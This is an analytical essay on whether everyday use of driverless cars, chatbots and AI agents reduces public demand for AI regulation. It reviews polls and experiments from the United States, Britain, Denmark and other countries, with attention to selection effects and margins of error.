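Self-driving taxis let us watch people get used to a physically dangerous AI system. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car and 71% would be uncomfortable doing so. People who had ridden in one were more comfortable, but people frightened of driverless cars were presumably less likely to try one.

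Trends in national opinion on driverless cars are mixed. The Daily Upside reports that in surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of people who would trust a driverless car rose from 9% to 13% in the year to February 2025. But the share of Americans who consider driverless vehicles the safest option has fallen from 18% in 2018 to 13%, according to Gallup figures in the Miami Herald. In J.D. Power's surveys, the share who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while confidence in it stayed flat, as Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened over a year, while more of them considered using it.

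People in San Francisco, where driverless cars are common, seem fairly positive about them. In a poll of 1,077 registered voters reported by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 39% had mixed feelings, and 18% reacted negatively. San Franciscans may have got used to the cars, but they may also have been keener to begin with. A July 2025 Marist Poll found that 31% of people in big cities were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 3% in small towns.

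Los Angeles is less encouraging for the companies. Waymo opened to the general public there in November 2024. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that, among 1,280 county residents surveyed between February and May 2026, only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi and most doubted its safety. LAist reports that 9% felt safe in a robotaxi, 12% in a ride-hailing car and 27% when driving themselves. The three-point gap between robotaxis and ride-hailing cars was much smaller than the gap between being driven and driving, which fits the psychometric finding that people fear what they can't control.

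Passengers learn little about deadly crashes from their own rides. Human drivers in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. If a robotaxi were ten times as deadly, someone who rode 3,000 miles a year in one for ten years would still have about a 99.6% chance of never having a ride that involved a death. Passengers who grow calmer may have learned that the car brakes smoothly, but they need crash statistics to know whether it is safer than a human driver. Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, and a passenger who relaxes after reading them has much better evidence than her own trips.

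Surveys suggest that people can accept self-driving cars and still want strict oversight. In a June 2026 poll, Texans supported the cars but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability for the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*). People in Toronto would let Waymo test its cars only with a human behind the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). In September, Minneapolis was considering a similar requirement for a human "safety monitor" in each car, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles...*). The pay requirement suggests that the proposal is about jobs as well as safety.

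Pollsters have mostly asked about comfort and willingness to ride, so we know much less about whether passengers want weaker rules than other people.

### Are AI agents more like cars or planes?

Familiarity seems most likely to weaken demand for safety rules when a technology harms people one at a time, lets its users feel in control, and would become less convenient under stricter rules. Familiarity has less effect when an independent body investigates every serious failure, because the investigations keep the public informed about the danger and keep officials working on it.

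In everyday use, AI agents look more like cars. Most of their mistakes, such as a wrong order or a deleted file, affect one person or business and never make the news. Users choose what an agent may do and can interrupt it, so they probably feel in control. Like Ruth, many would also lose time or money if a law required them to approve every step.

At their worst, agents could be more like planes. Millions of people may use agents that run on the same model, so one flaw could harm many of them at once. A user who turns on auto-approve also gives up some control, as a passenger does. In the psychometric model, the potential for widespread harm and the loss of control should both increase dread, but only if people are aware of them. A passenger in a driverless car can see that nobody is in the driver's seat, but someone whose agent works in the background may hardly think about who is in control.

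AI oversight also lacks much of what sustains aviation safety. The European Union and California require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents to officials. These rules help, but they do much less than an independent board that investigates accidents and publishes the causes. Without such a board, people may hear little about failures that didn't affect them.

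Researchers don't yet know how these features combine for AI. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity among the factors that influence how risky people think AI is, but notes a lack of systematic research on how those perceptions form. If the history of cars is a guide, people who rely on agents will turn first against rules that interrupt them, such as the payment confirmations proposed in Ruth's state. They will probably be slower to turn against safety standards that only developers have to meet.

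## Does using AI change what people want from government?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are more comfortable with one than people who haven't, but the ride may not be the reason. Likewise, heavy users of AI, including chatbots and agents, tend to view it more favourably than non-users do, but that doesn't establish that using AI improves people's opinion of it or weakens their wish for rules. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign people to use AI, or at least question the same people before and after they start.

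### What users thought before they were users

Suppose 50% of AI users and 70% of non-users want stricter rules. That 20-point gap is the sum of two parts:

gap between users and non-users = effect of use + gap that would exist if nobody had used AI

The second part of the gap is the selection effect. A survey taken at one moment measures only the sum of the two parts, so it can't distinguish a 20-point gap that arose because using AI turned people against rules from one that arose because people who already disliked rules signed up first and use had no effect.

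*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) used a Pew survey to look for a link between using generative AI and attitudes to AI. The analysis controlled for age, income, education and political ideology, among other things, but the paper acknowledges that two people who match on all of these can still differ in how much they like new technology. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they had used a chatbot, but their study has the same limitation.

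Some of these correlations are hard to interpret. In one survey of company managers, those at firms with extensive AI experience were more likely to oppose AI regulation but also more likely to express concern about AI. These managers may have learned from experience about both the dangers of AI and the cost of regulation. Or the firms with the most to lose from regulation may have been the first to adopt AI.

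A Danish panel shows how large the selection effect can be. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 5,899 people in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2024. Both times they asked whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. By 2024, 1,195 had used ChatGPT. That year, 55.7% of these users thought the benefits were greater, compared with 29.3% of the others, a gap of 26.4 points. The gap between the same two groups was also 26.4 points in 2022 (61.5% and 35.1%), when nobody in the study could have used ChatGPT, so the 2024 gap alone is not evidence that using ChatGPT changed people's views.

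Both groups had become less positive, by almost the same amount. If their views would also have changed equally without ChatGPT, then using it did not affect the share who saw mainly benefits. The share answering "don't know" fell slightly among users, from 18.9% to 17.2%, but rose among the others from 42.7% to 45.1%.

Isaksen and colleagues find a larger effect because they compare people who gave the same answer in 2022. Among those who were unsure then, 29% of the later ChatGPT users saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of the others. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, the researchers estimate that using ChatGPT roughly tripled the odds of coming to see mainly benefits rather than staying unsure. They conclude that trying an AI tool reduces uncertainty, mostly in AI's favour.

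That comparison could show a difference even if nobody's real opinion changed, because people may answer surveys a little carelessly. Someone who usually leans towards AI might say "don't know" in 2022 and give a more typical answer in 2024. The later ChatGPT users included many more people who lean this way, so more of those who were unsure in 2022 would move to "benefits" even if they had never opened ChatGPT. This would also explain why, among people who saw mainly benefits in 2022, 71% of the later ChatGPT users still did in 2024, compared with 52% of the others. Adjusting for age and education removes only part of the problem, since the two groups also differed in how they felt about AI.

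The panel provides strong evidence about selection, but only weak evidence about regulation because its questions didn't cover it. The participants were 65 on average, about half had diabetes, and only 13% of the ChatGPT users said they used it often.

### Three office tasks with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether using AI weakens demand for oversight. In July 2023, the researchers asked 1,041 working-age British adults to improve a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI and government. Half of the participants finished within about 28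 minutes. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should have started out with much the same opinions, so a gap in their answers is probably an effect of using ChatGPT.

| Share who agreed, or thought it likely | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% |
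| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| Technology will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% |

Only the last difference is small enough to be due to chance. The result for government limits is the best evidence that using AI can weaken a preference for oversight, although the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points. The findings contradicted the researchers' advance prediction that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs.

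A majority of the ChatGPT group still wanted limits. If every working-age Briton reacted the same way and the effect never wore off, support for limits would fall from about two thirds to a little under three fifths. That could matter in a close vote on a particular rule, but it would not turn the public against regulation.

It is less clear why people changed their minds. Someone who watches ChatGPT fix an email learns something about whether AI could be useful to her, so the first two rows could reflect learning from experience. But she learns almost nothing from the task about whether AI threatens humanity, and agreement with that statement fell most. The affect heuristic would explain this better, since finding ChatGPT useful could have made AI in general seem less dangerous.

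People who used ChatGPT were also more supportive of state-backed training for anyone who wants better skills, scoring 0.21 points above the control group's 4.13 on a five-point scale. Support for unemployment benefits and for a guaranteed job rose by less, and those increases could be due to chance. ChatGPT users placed themselves about a third of a point further left on an eleven-point scale.

The researchers call this a "sociotropic" response, meaning that people who expect to do well out of AI still worry about its effects on others. The abstract of the journal article *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025) reports stronger support for policies such as retraining but does not mention the fall in support for limits. In another survey of British workers, people who expected to gain from AI supported redistribution about as much as those who expected to lose,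 which fits the sociotropic interpretation.

One reason to doubt this explanation is that the researchers had not planned it before they saw the data. Another is that the rise in support for training came entirely from men. At the end of the survey, participants also wrote about what they thought mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work. The ChatGPT group gave slightly less space to job losses and government help, but a new concern for others should have led them to give these topics more. The two texts in the second task also argued for and against a universal basic income, and participants with ChatGPT could read its opinion of those arguments. An opinion sympathetic to basic income might have moved some of them to the left without any thought about AI.

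Together, the two results suggest that using AI could change the kind of government action people want. Someone who has found ChatGPT helpful may see less need to restrict it and more need to help workers adapt. A poll that asked only about "government action on AI", or only counted how many people want limits, could miss that shift.

The written answers are also the experiment's closest measure of priority, because nobody had suggested topics to the participants. Using ChatGPT made no difference to how much they wrote about safety and ethics, even though it had lowered their agreement that AI is a threat. But the question was about the labour market, so it is a poor test of how safety ranks against other issues. The researchers also had to discard 37 answers from the ChatGPT group because the participants had apparently used ChatGPT to answer the question, which is unusually direct evidence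 of reliance on AI.

All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, when only about one in six people YouGov contacted did. Two thirds were men and nearly four fifths had degrees. Most were still beginners, and 23% said they never used their account. Haslberger and colleagues argue that complete newcomers might have reacted more strongly. Newcomers might equally have reacted less, if account holders were more easily impressed. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) also reports the researchers' warning that few workplaces had adopted these tools in mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as it becomes clearer who wins and who loses.

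### More comfort, no less support for regulation

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) asked about regulation more directly in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*. In January 2025 they put 680 Americans into online discussion groups of five. Each group talked for ten minutes at a time about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others each had one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation. Everyone answered the same questions about AI before and after the discussions.

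The chat assistant made people more comfortable with AI on social media, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale compared with the groups that had no AI. They were also more inclined to think that AI-generated content is accurate. But the assistant had no visible effect on whether they agreed that "AI should be regulated to prevent misuse and ensure ethical use" (an estimated change of −0.003 points). The estimates for the other three tools were between −0.08 and +0.09, and none was distinguishable from zero.

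This is what one would expect if comfort and the wish for rules are separate, as they are for an airline passenger who is relaxed but still wants inspectors to check the engines. But it doesn't contradict the British result. The British fall of 8.3 percentage points equals about 0.18 standard deviations. If the American answers had a standard deviation of around one point, an effect of the same size would be a fall of 0.18 points, which is inside the margin of error for the chat assistant (about −0.24 to +0.24 points). Members of a group may also have influenced one another, which would make the estimate even less certain.

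The wording may matter too. Few people will object to preventing misuse, even if they have just enjoyed using a chatbot, but "limit the use of some forms of AI" suggests they might lose something.

The British and American participants also had different experiences of AI. The Britons used ChatGPT by themselves, on tasks where it helped them and bothered nobody else, while the Americans had to read what other people wrote with AI. Americans in groups with the chat assistant rated the comments as less informative than those in groups without AI did, and all four tools led to more "dislikes". People who like using AI but dislike the effects of others using it have a reason to want rules for it.

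### Working for an algorithm

Many people encounter AI when someone else uses it to make a decision about them, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. In a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, political scientists tested whether this experience changes people's opinions. In February 2023 they asked American workers whether they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human to make government decisions, including where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should get food stamps. The workers also applied for a follow-up job.

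Three days later, each worker learned whether they had got the better task, which paid $3 instead of $1, and who had made the decision. Half were told that an algorithm had decided, and the other half that a named member of staff had. The assignment was actually random, and both tasks involved the same work. Four to seven days after the job, the workers received a final survey that appeared to come from an unrelated employer and repeated the questions about government. Of the 2,375 workers the researchers had invited, 1,502 completed it.

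Having an algorithm as a boss didn't change workers' support for algorithms in government, whether it had given them the better job or turned them down. In the algorithm group, 73% later recalled correctly who was in charge. Workers in that group evidently minded, at least a little, because they were less satisfied and put in less effort than people who thought a human had assigned them.

The job also contained a second experiment, in which every worker read and rated eight short comments by experts. For some workers most of the comments described benefits of AI, for others most described risks, and for the rest they were about fashion. Days later, in the survey from the other employer, the workers who had read about benefits were more supportive of algorithms in government. On where to step up enforcement against illegal building, for example, reading about benefits raised support by 12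 percentage points and reading about risks lowered it by 8. Sceptics also became more favourable after reading about benefits.

The workers disliked leaving parole and other decisions to punish individuals to algorithms from the start, and the comments had little effect on those opinions. Information hasn't always changed policy views in other experiments either. Haslberger and colleagues cite a study by Gallego and colleagues, in which learning about technological risks made people more willing to slow technological change but no more supportive of compensation for workers, and experiments by Zhang, in which information about automation changed people's beliefs but not the policies they wanted.

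Still, eight comments influenced the workers' views on policy more than an encounter with an algorithm that affected their pay. If that holds more widely, people's policy views may depend more on what they hear about AI than on their own experience with it. A public that uses AI every day could then become more or less worried depending on the news.

### Why use mattered in one experiment and not in another

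The British participants controlled the tool they used, and most of them rated it useful, while the American workers were judged by an algorithm. A pleasant experience can't fully explain the difference between the two groups, because even workers whom the algorithm favoured didn't become more positive about algorithms. Perhaps it matters more that the British participants could see what ChatGPT did with an email they had read themselves. The workers saw only the algorithm's decision, so they couldn't learn from it how well algorithms judge people.

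Timing probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the British and Mechanical Turk results. An effect could have worn off before the final Mechanical Turk survey, which came days after the job, but the workers had also answered the questions about government immediately after the job, and there was no effect then either. The British researchers asked their questions within minutes, so nobody knows whether the fall in support for limits lasted until the following week.

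The experiments also measured different things. The Mechanical Turk experiment measured support for using AI in government, which is only loosely related to demand for oversight. A person can oppose regulating ChatGPT and still object to an algorithm deciding who gets parole. The null result is therefore weaker evidence about regulation than it first appears.

The most important difference may be whether the researchers made the connection between experience and policy apparent to participants. People often keep personal experiences separate from their political opinions unless news coverage or politicians link the two. The British participants knew that the study was about generative AI, and those in the ChatGPT group had used it just before answering the questions about government. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to be impressed. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers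 hid the connection by sending the last survey under another name.

Everyday life is usually closer to the second arrangement. A person polled about AI regulation may have last used ChatGPT that morning to plan a meal, and may be thinking about something she saw on television. The British experiment shows that using AI can lower support for limits when the use is fresh in people's minds, but it probably overstates how much a single session would affect a voter months later.

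People like Ruth rely on an agent for part of their income, whereas none of the participants in these experiments had anything to lose from a rule about AI once the study ended. The experiments therefore can't show how a lasting stake in an AI service affects what people want from government. That effect could be larger than the effect of half an hour of office tasks.

### Weeks of use instead of minutes

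A single session can show learning or enthusiasm, but not habituation, which comes from repetition. The British participants who became less worried had tried something new and formed an impression of it. Their reaction might even be the opposite of habituation, if the excitement of a first success with ChatGPT fades with repeated use.

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 89 Americans agreed to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks about topics such as stress, relationships and health. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the first group, and satisfaction with AI rose by 11 points more. The first group started out less satisfied, so part of its larger gain in satisfaction may just be catching up.

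Five weeks of daily conversation made people fonder of a chatbot but didn't clearly change their attitudes to AI as a whole. Compared with the other group, the daily users' positive attitudes to AI rose by 3 points and their negative attitudes fell by 1, but neither difference was statistically significant. Similarly, people in the surveillance studies could get used to a camera in their home while staying uneasy about surveillance.

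Repeated use doesn't seem to make people indifferent to a chatbot, at least at first. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, and they felt closer to it. The ratings may have risen because people got better at using the chatbot or discovered more that it could do.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with the participants in the five-week experiment a year later, in August 2025, and 114 of the original 149 responded. It found no detectable difference between the people who had talked to a chatbot every day and those who hadn't, either in their attitudes to AI or in how dependent on it they felt. With so few participants, the follow-up could have missed anything short of a fairly large difference. Many people in the comparison group had probably also started using AI in the meantime,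 which would have made the two groups more alike.

If people get used to AI over a year, their feelings about it, both positive and negative, should weaken. Learning that AI is useful should instead make people more positive, and learning that it is harmful should make them more negative. But this follow-up could not have shown that using AI caused such a change, because it had no comparison group that had agreed to avoid AI for the year. The news, or answering the same questions again, might have had the same effect. The researchers also didn't ask what participants wanted from government, so even clear signs of habituation would not have shown whether it weakens demand for rules.

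## Has demand for AI regulation fallen as use has spread?

An experiment can show how half an hour with ChatGPT changes someone's opinions, but the worry is about whole countries over several years. If routine use makes people lose interest in regulation, demand for it should fall as use spreads, and heavy users should want it less than non-users do. Most of the polling comes from the United States, where concern about AI is about as high as it was in 2023 and support for regulation has recently risen a little. Heavy users are somewhat less keen on regulation than other people, but most still want more of it.

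### Trends since 2023

Only asking the same question repeatedly can show a trend, because answers about AI depend heavily on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that used random samples and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. But the positive share was 9% in a Pew Research Center survey, which asked whether people were more excited than concerned and offered a middle answer that 37% chose. In a Quinnipiac University poll, where nearly everyone picked a side, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm. If someone compared a Quinnipiac figure from one year with a Pew figure from the next, opinion might appear to have collapsed even if it hadn't changed.

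The share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew changed the question in 2026, which may explain part of the last increase.

Two polling organisations have repeated questions about concern over the same years. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good and whether people trust businesses to use it responsibly. Bentley-Gallup (2025) found that 31% did, ten points more than in 2023, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports 27% for 2026.

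| Share of American adults | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT | 18% | 34% | 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |

Concern about AI in Pew's surveys has hardly changed since 2023. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited had risen from 38% in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in the summer of 2023. Fewer than a fifth of adults had tried ChatGPT by then, so news about AI probably contributed more to the rise than personal use did.

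Concern about AI fell in the Gallup series, but by 2026 most of that fall had reversed, even though people had become more familiar with AI. Bentley-Gallup's *Public Desire for Businesses to Speak Out Hits New Low* (2024) quotes Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, who linked the earlier fall to growing familiarity. Either familiarity didn't cause the fall, or a stronger influence later outweighed it.

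One survey provides contrary evidence. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that polls Americans about business, found that the share of the public expecting AI to be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58% in autumn 2025 to 70% in April 2026. Among investors, the share rose from 80% to 94% and then fell to 76% over roughly the same period, so the survey's swings may not mean much. People who expect AI to be a net positive may also want it regulated.

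Comparable figures on regulation itself cover less than a year. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive-aligned pollster, and its leaning could affect how it words questions. If the wording stayed the same, this would bias the 66% figure more than the six-point rise.

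Poll questions about the pace of AI can't be used to extend this trend. In September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew's figure in February was 63%. But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while hardly any of AP-NORC's could have, since 99% chose another answer. The similar results therefore don't show that opinion was unchanged.

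Flat national figures are also weaker evidence against an effect of use than they seem. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT lowered support for government limits by about 8 points. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose by 26 points between 2023 and 2026. If ChatGPT had the same effect on all the new users, and the effect lasted, national support would fall by only about 2 points (0.26 × 8), which an ordinary poll could easily miss. Pollsters looking for such an effect have to separate users from non-users.

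### The Annenberg panel

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. The research centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Most of them (1,241) took part both times.

The researchers grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it "many times" or "almost every day", light users a few times at most, and non-users never. Everyone said whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In June and July, they answered as follows:

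| Group | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users (253 people) | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light users (583 people) | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy users (483 people) | 63% | 29% | 6% |
| Everyone | 68% | 22% | 8% |

Heavy users were less likely than others to want more regulation, but few of them wanted less. They were about twice as likely as non-users to say the amount of regulation was "about right" and half as likely to say it was "too much".

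"About right" is hard to interpret because people are comparing the rules they want with the rules they think exist. A heavy user who has seen a chatbot refuse dangerous requests might assume the law requires it to, and be satisfied for that reason. If Congress passed a strict AI law, the share answering "too little" should fall even if nobody had become less worried. Political scientists call it a **thermostatic response** when people ask for less of a policy because the government has supplied more of it.

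The groups are small, so the gaps between them are uncertain. The survey has a design effect of 1.67, which means that weighting the answers to match the population costs it some precision. Dividing by 1.67 shows that the 483 heavy users are worth about 289 people in a simple random sample, and the 253 non-users about 151. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in two groups and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are these reduced sizes, the margin of error on the gap is

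1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*m*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*m*₂]

The margin of error for gaps between heavy users and non-users is about 9 points. The gap in "too little" is 8 points, so the true gap could be as large as 17 points or slightly reversed. The 14-point gap in "about right" has a margin of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the spring survey, heavy users were 10 points less likely than light users to say "too little" (60% against 70%), with a margin of about 7. Heavy users therefore probably want somewhat less regulation than others, but the size of the difference is unclear. These margins are approximate because they assume that weighting reduces precision equally in every group.

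Demand among heavy users rose from 60% to 63% between the two surveys. If habituation reduced demand, we would expect a fall, but a 3-point change is well within the margin of error. The researchers also regrouped people by their use in each survey, so someone who used AI daily in February but had given it up by June would count first as a heavy user and then as a non-user. Reported use fell between the surveys, with heavy users going from 38% of the public to 34% and non-users from 16% to 21%. The rise in demand could therefore reflect people leaving and joining the heavy-user group.

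Following the same individuals avoids part of this problem. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1). The drop in use explains very little of that rise, because moving 4% of the public from a group where 60% say "too little" to one where 67% do would raise the total by only about 0.3 points. A large fall in demand over those months is very unlikely, but the survey can't show what happens when use grows, because use fell.

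Opinions differ much more by party than by use. In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. About a third of each party's supporters were heavy users, so party differences can't explain much of the gap between heavy users and everyone else. Age might explain some of it, because people aged 30 to 49 were the most likely to be heavy users and the least likely to say "too little".

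### What heavy users are optimistic about

Heavy users were far more positive about AI than non-users, which makes the modest difference in their views on regulation more surprising. The summer survey also asked what effect AI would have over the next ten years:

| Expect a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
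| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are most optimistic about effects for which they have some evidence of their own, such as whether a chatbot helps them learn. They can't see where their data go or how many jobs will disappear, and on those subjects they were as pessimistic as people who never used AI. This looks more like learning from experience than a general decline in concern, although people who expected AI to help them learn may also have been the first to use it.

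If people want regulation mainly to protect jobs and privacy, a good experience with a chatbot gives them little reason to change their minds. Even people who are very optimistic about AI can want more rules. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), which covers the spring survey, 43% of people who expected AI to have a "very positive" impact on the country said the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a "very negative" impact.

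The largest change between the two surveys was in attitudes to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and support fell from 21% to 14%. Opposition rose by almost the same amount among heavy and light users (both from 48% to 60%) as among non-users (from 53% to 64%).

Heavy users changed their minds about data centres as much as everyone else did, although they depend on data centres more and so might have been more tolerant of them. They may not have connected the chatbot on their phone with a building site down the road, or they may want the building to go somewhere else. The change shows that opinion on an AI-related issue can move by 12 points in a few months, but it doesn't measure demand for AI regulation, because people can object to a data centre over electricity costs without having any view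 on AI safety.

### If everyone became a heavy user

The Annenberg figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference heavy use could make. In the summer survey, 34% of the public were heavy users, 45% were light users and 21% were non-users. Multiplying each group's share of the population by its support for more regulation reproduces the national figure:

(0.34 × 63%) + (0.45 × 70%) + (0.21 × 71%) ≈ 68%

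If everyone adopted heavy users' current views, 63% of the public would still want the government to do more, a fall of 5 points.

The calculation illustrates the size of the gap but should not be treated as a forecast, because it assumes that use causes the whole difference between the groups. In the Danish panel, people who later used ChatGPT were already more positive about AI than others before it came out, by the same margin. If the American gap is also a selection effect, demand would stay at 68% even if everyone became a heavy user.

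The real effect could also be larger than 5 points. The survey groups Ruth, who lets an agent spend her money and has let her clerk go, with someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening. If many more people come to depend on agents as she does, heavy users' views could change. If everyone in a country used AI heavily, its jobs, accidents and laws would also be different, which could affect what people wanted from government. Today's figure for heavy users is itself uncertain, since it could be anywhere from about 57% to 69% from sampling error alone.

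### Other surveys of users

Two other pollsters found similarly small differences. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) presents an October survey of 2,980 people by the University of Southern California (USC). In that survey, 76% of all respondents and 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Navigator's poll, 66% of all respondents and 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation. Repeating the Annenberg calculation with these figures gives a fall of 3 points for USC and 4 for Navigator.

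The agreement is reassuring because the organisations have different interests. Navigator leans progressive, and the USC survey came from a centre for climate journalism that was making a podcast about data centres. Annenberg describes its work as nonpartisan. A pollster who favoured regulation might word a question in a way that raised overall support, but such wording wouldn't obviously make users and non-users answer alike.

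In the USC figures, demand for regulation was highest among occasional users. It was 76% among non-users, 84% among people who used AI less than monthly, 78% among monthly users, 77% among weekly users and 73% among daily users. Among people who use AI at all, demand was somewhat lower among those who use it more, which is consistent with the worry that getting used to AI reduces demand for oversight. But demand was also lower among non-users than among occasional users, so trying AI doesn't seem to be enough to reduce it. Occasional users may include many people who tried AI and didn't like it.

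AI users can be worried and enthusiastic at once. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in summer 2026, almost the same as the 50% of all adults. Navigator, however, found that 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who rarely or never used AI. The wording of the questions may explain why the results differ. Navigator asked people to weigh hope against anxiety, so someone who was very worried but even more hopeful would count as hopeful. Daily users may worry about as much as others do but be more hopeful.

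Rutgers also found that 59% of adults wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Since 27% used AI every day, at least 60% of daily users must have objected to each of these uses, even if everyone who accepted it was a daily user. Using AI every day evidently doesn't make most people willing to let it make such decisions.

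Daily users' calm about AI may rest on less knowledge than they think they have gained from using it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when the researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%.

Rutgers drew its sample from people who take online surveys, who may use AI more than the public does. Roser left polls of this kind out of his comparison. As an example of how they can mislead, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and found 3%.

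### Countries with more AI use

If use reduces demand for rules, countries where more people use AI might want less regulation. English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) analysed YouGov surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries in 2025. Respondents chose between effective regulation, even if it slowed AI down, and free development with less regulation. Results from four of the countries show how loose the link with use is:

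| Country | Use AI weekly in personal life | Prefer effective regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23% | 78% |
| Romania | 35% | 55% |
| United States | 37% | 71% |
| Spain | 41% | 73% |

Britain had the lowest use and the highest support for regulation, which fits the worry that use reduces demand for oversight. But among the other three countries, support was higher where use was higher. Four countries are too few to establish either pattern, and they also differ in wealth, politics and trust in government. Romania and Spain have fairly similar use and are both subject to the European Union's AI law, yet their support for regulation differed by 18 points.

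Spain is the most useful case because its public uses AI a lot and likes it. Among Spaniards, 37% had positive feelings about AI and 20% had negative ones, while 49% thought its benefits outweighed its risks and 18% thought the opposite. Nearly three quarters still preferred effective regulation, and only 16% preferred free development, so a public can evidently be comfortable with AI and still want government to control it.

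A second international study offers evidence about familiarity with AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that AI requires regulation ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with Britain at 5.54 and the United States at 5.40. They examined many possible influences on these answers, including age, income and perceived risk, but not AI use.

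They did find that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, after controlling for the other factors. Respondents counted as knowledgeable if they correctly answered three factual questions, on face recognition, deepfakes and the company Anthropic. If people wanted rules only because AI was unfamiliar, those who knew more should have been less supportive. But the Rutgers results suggest that using AI every day adds little knowledge, so this finding may not apply to heavy users.

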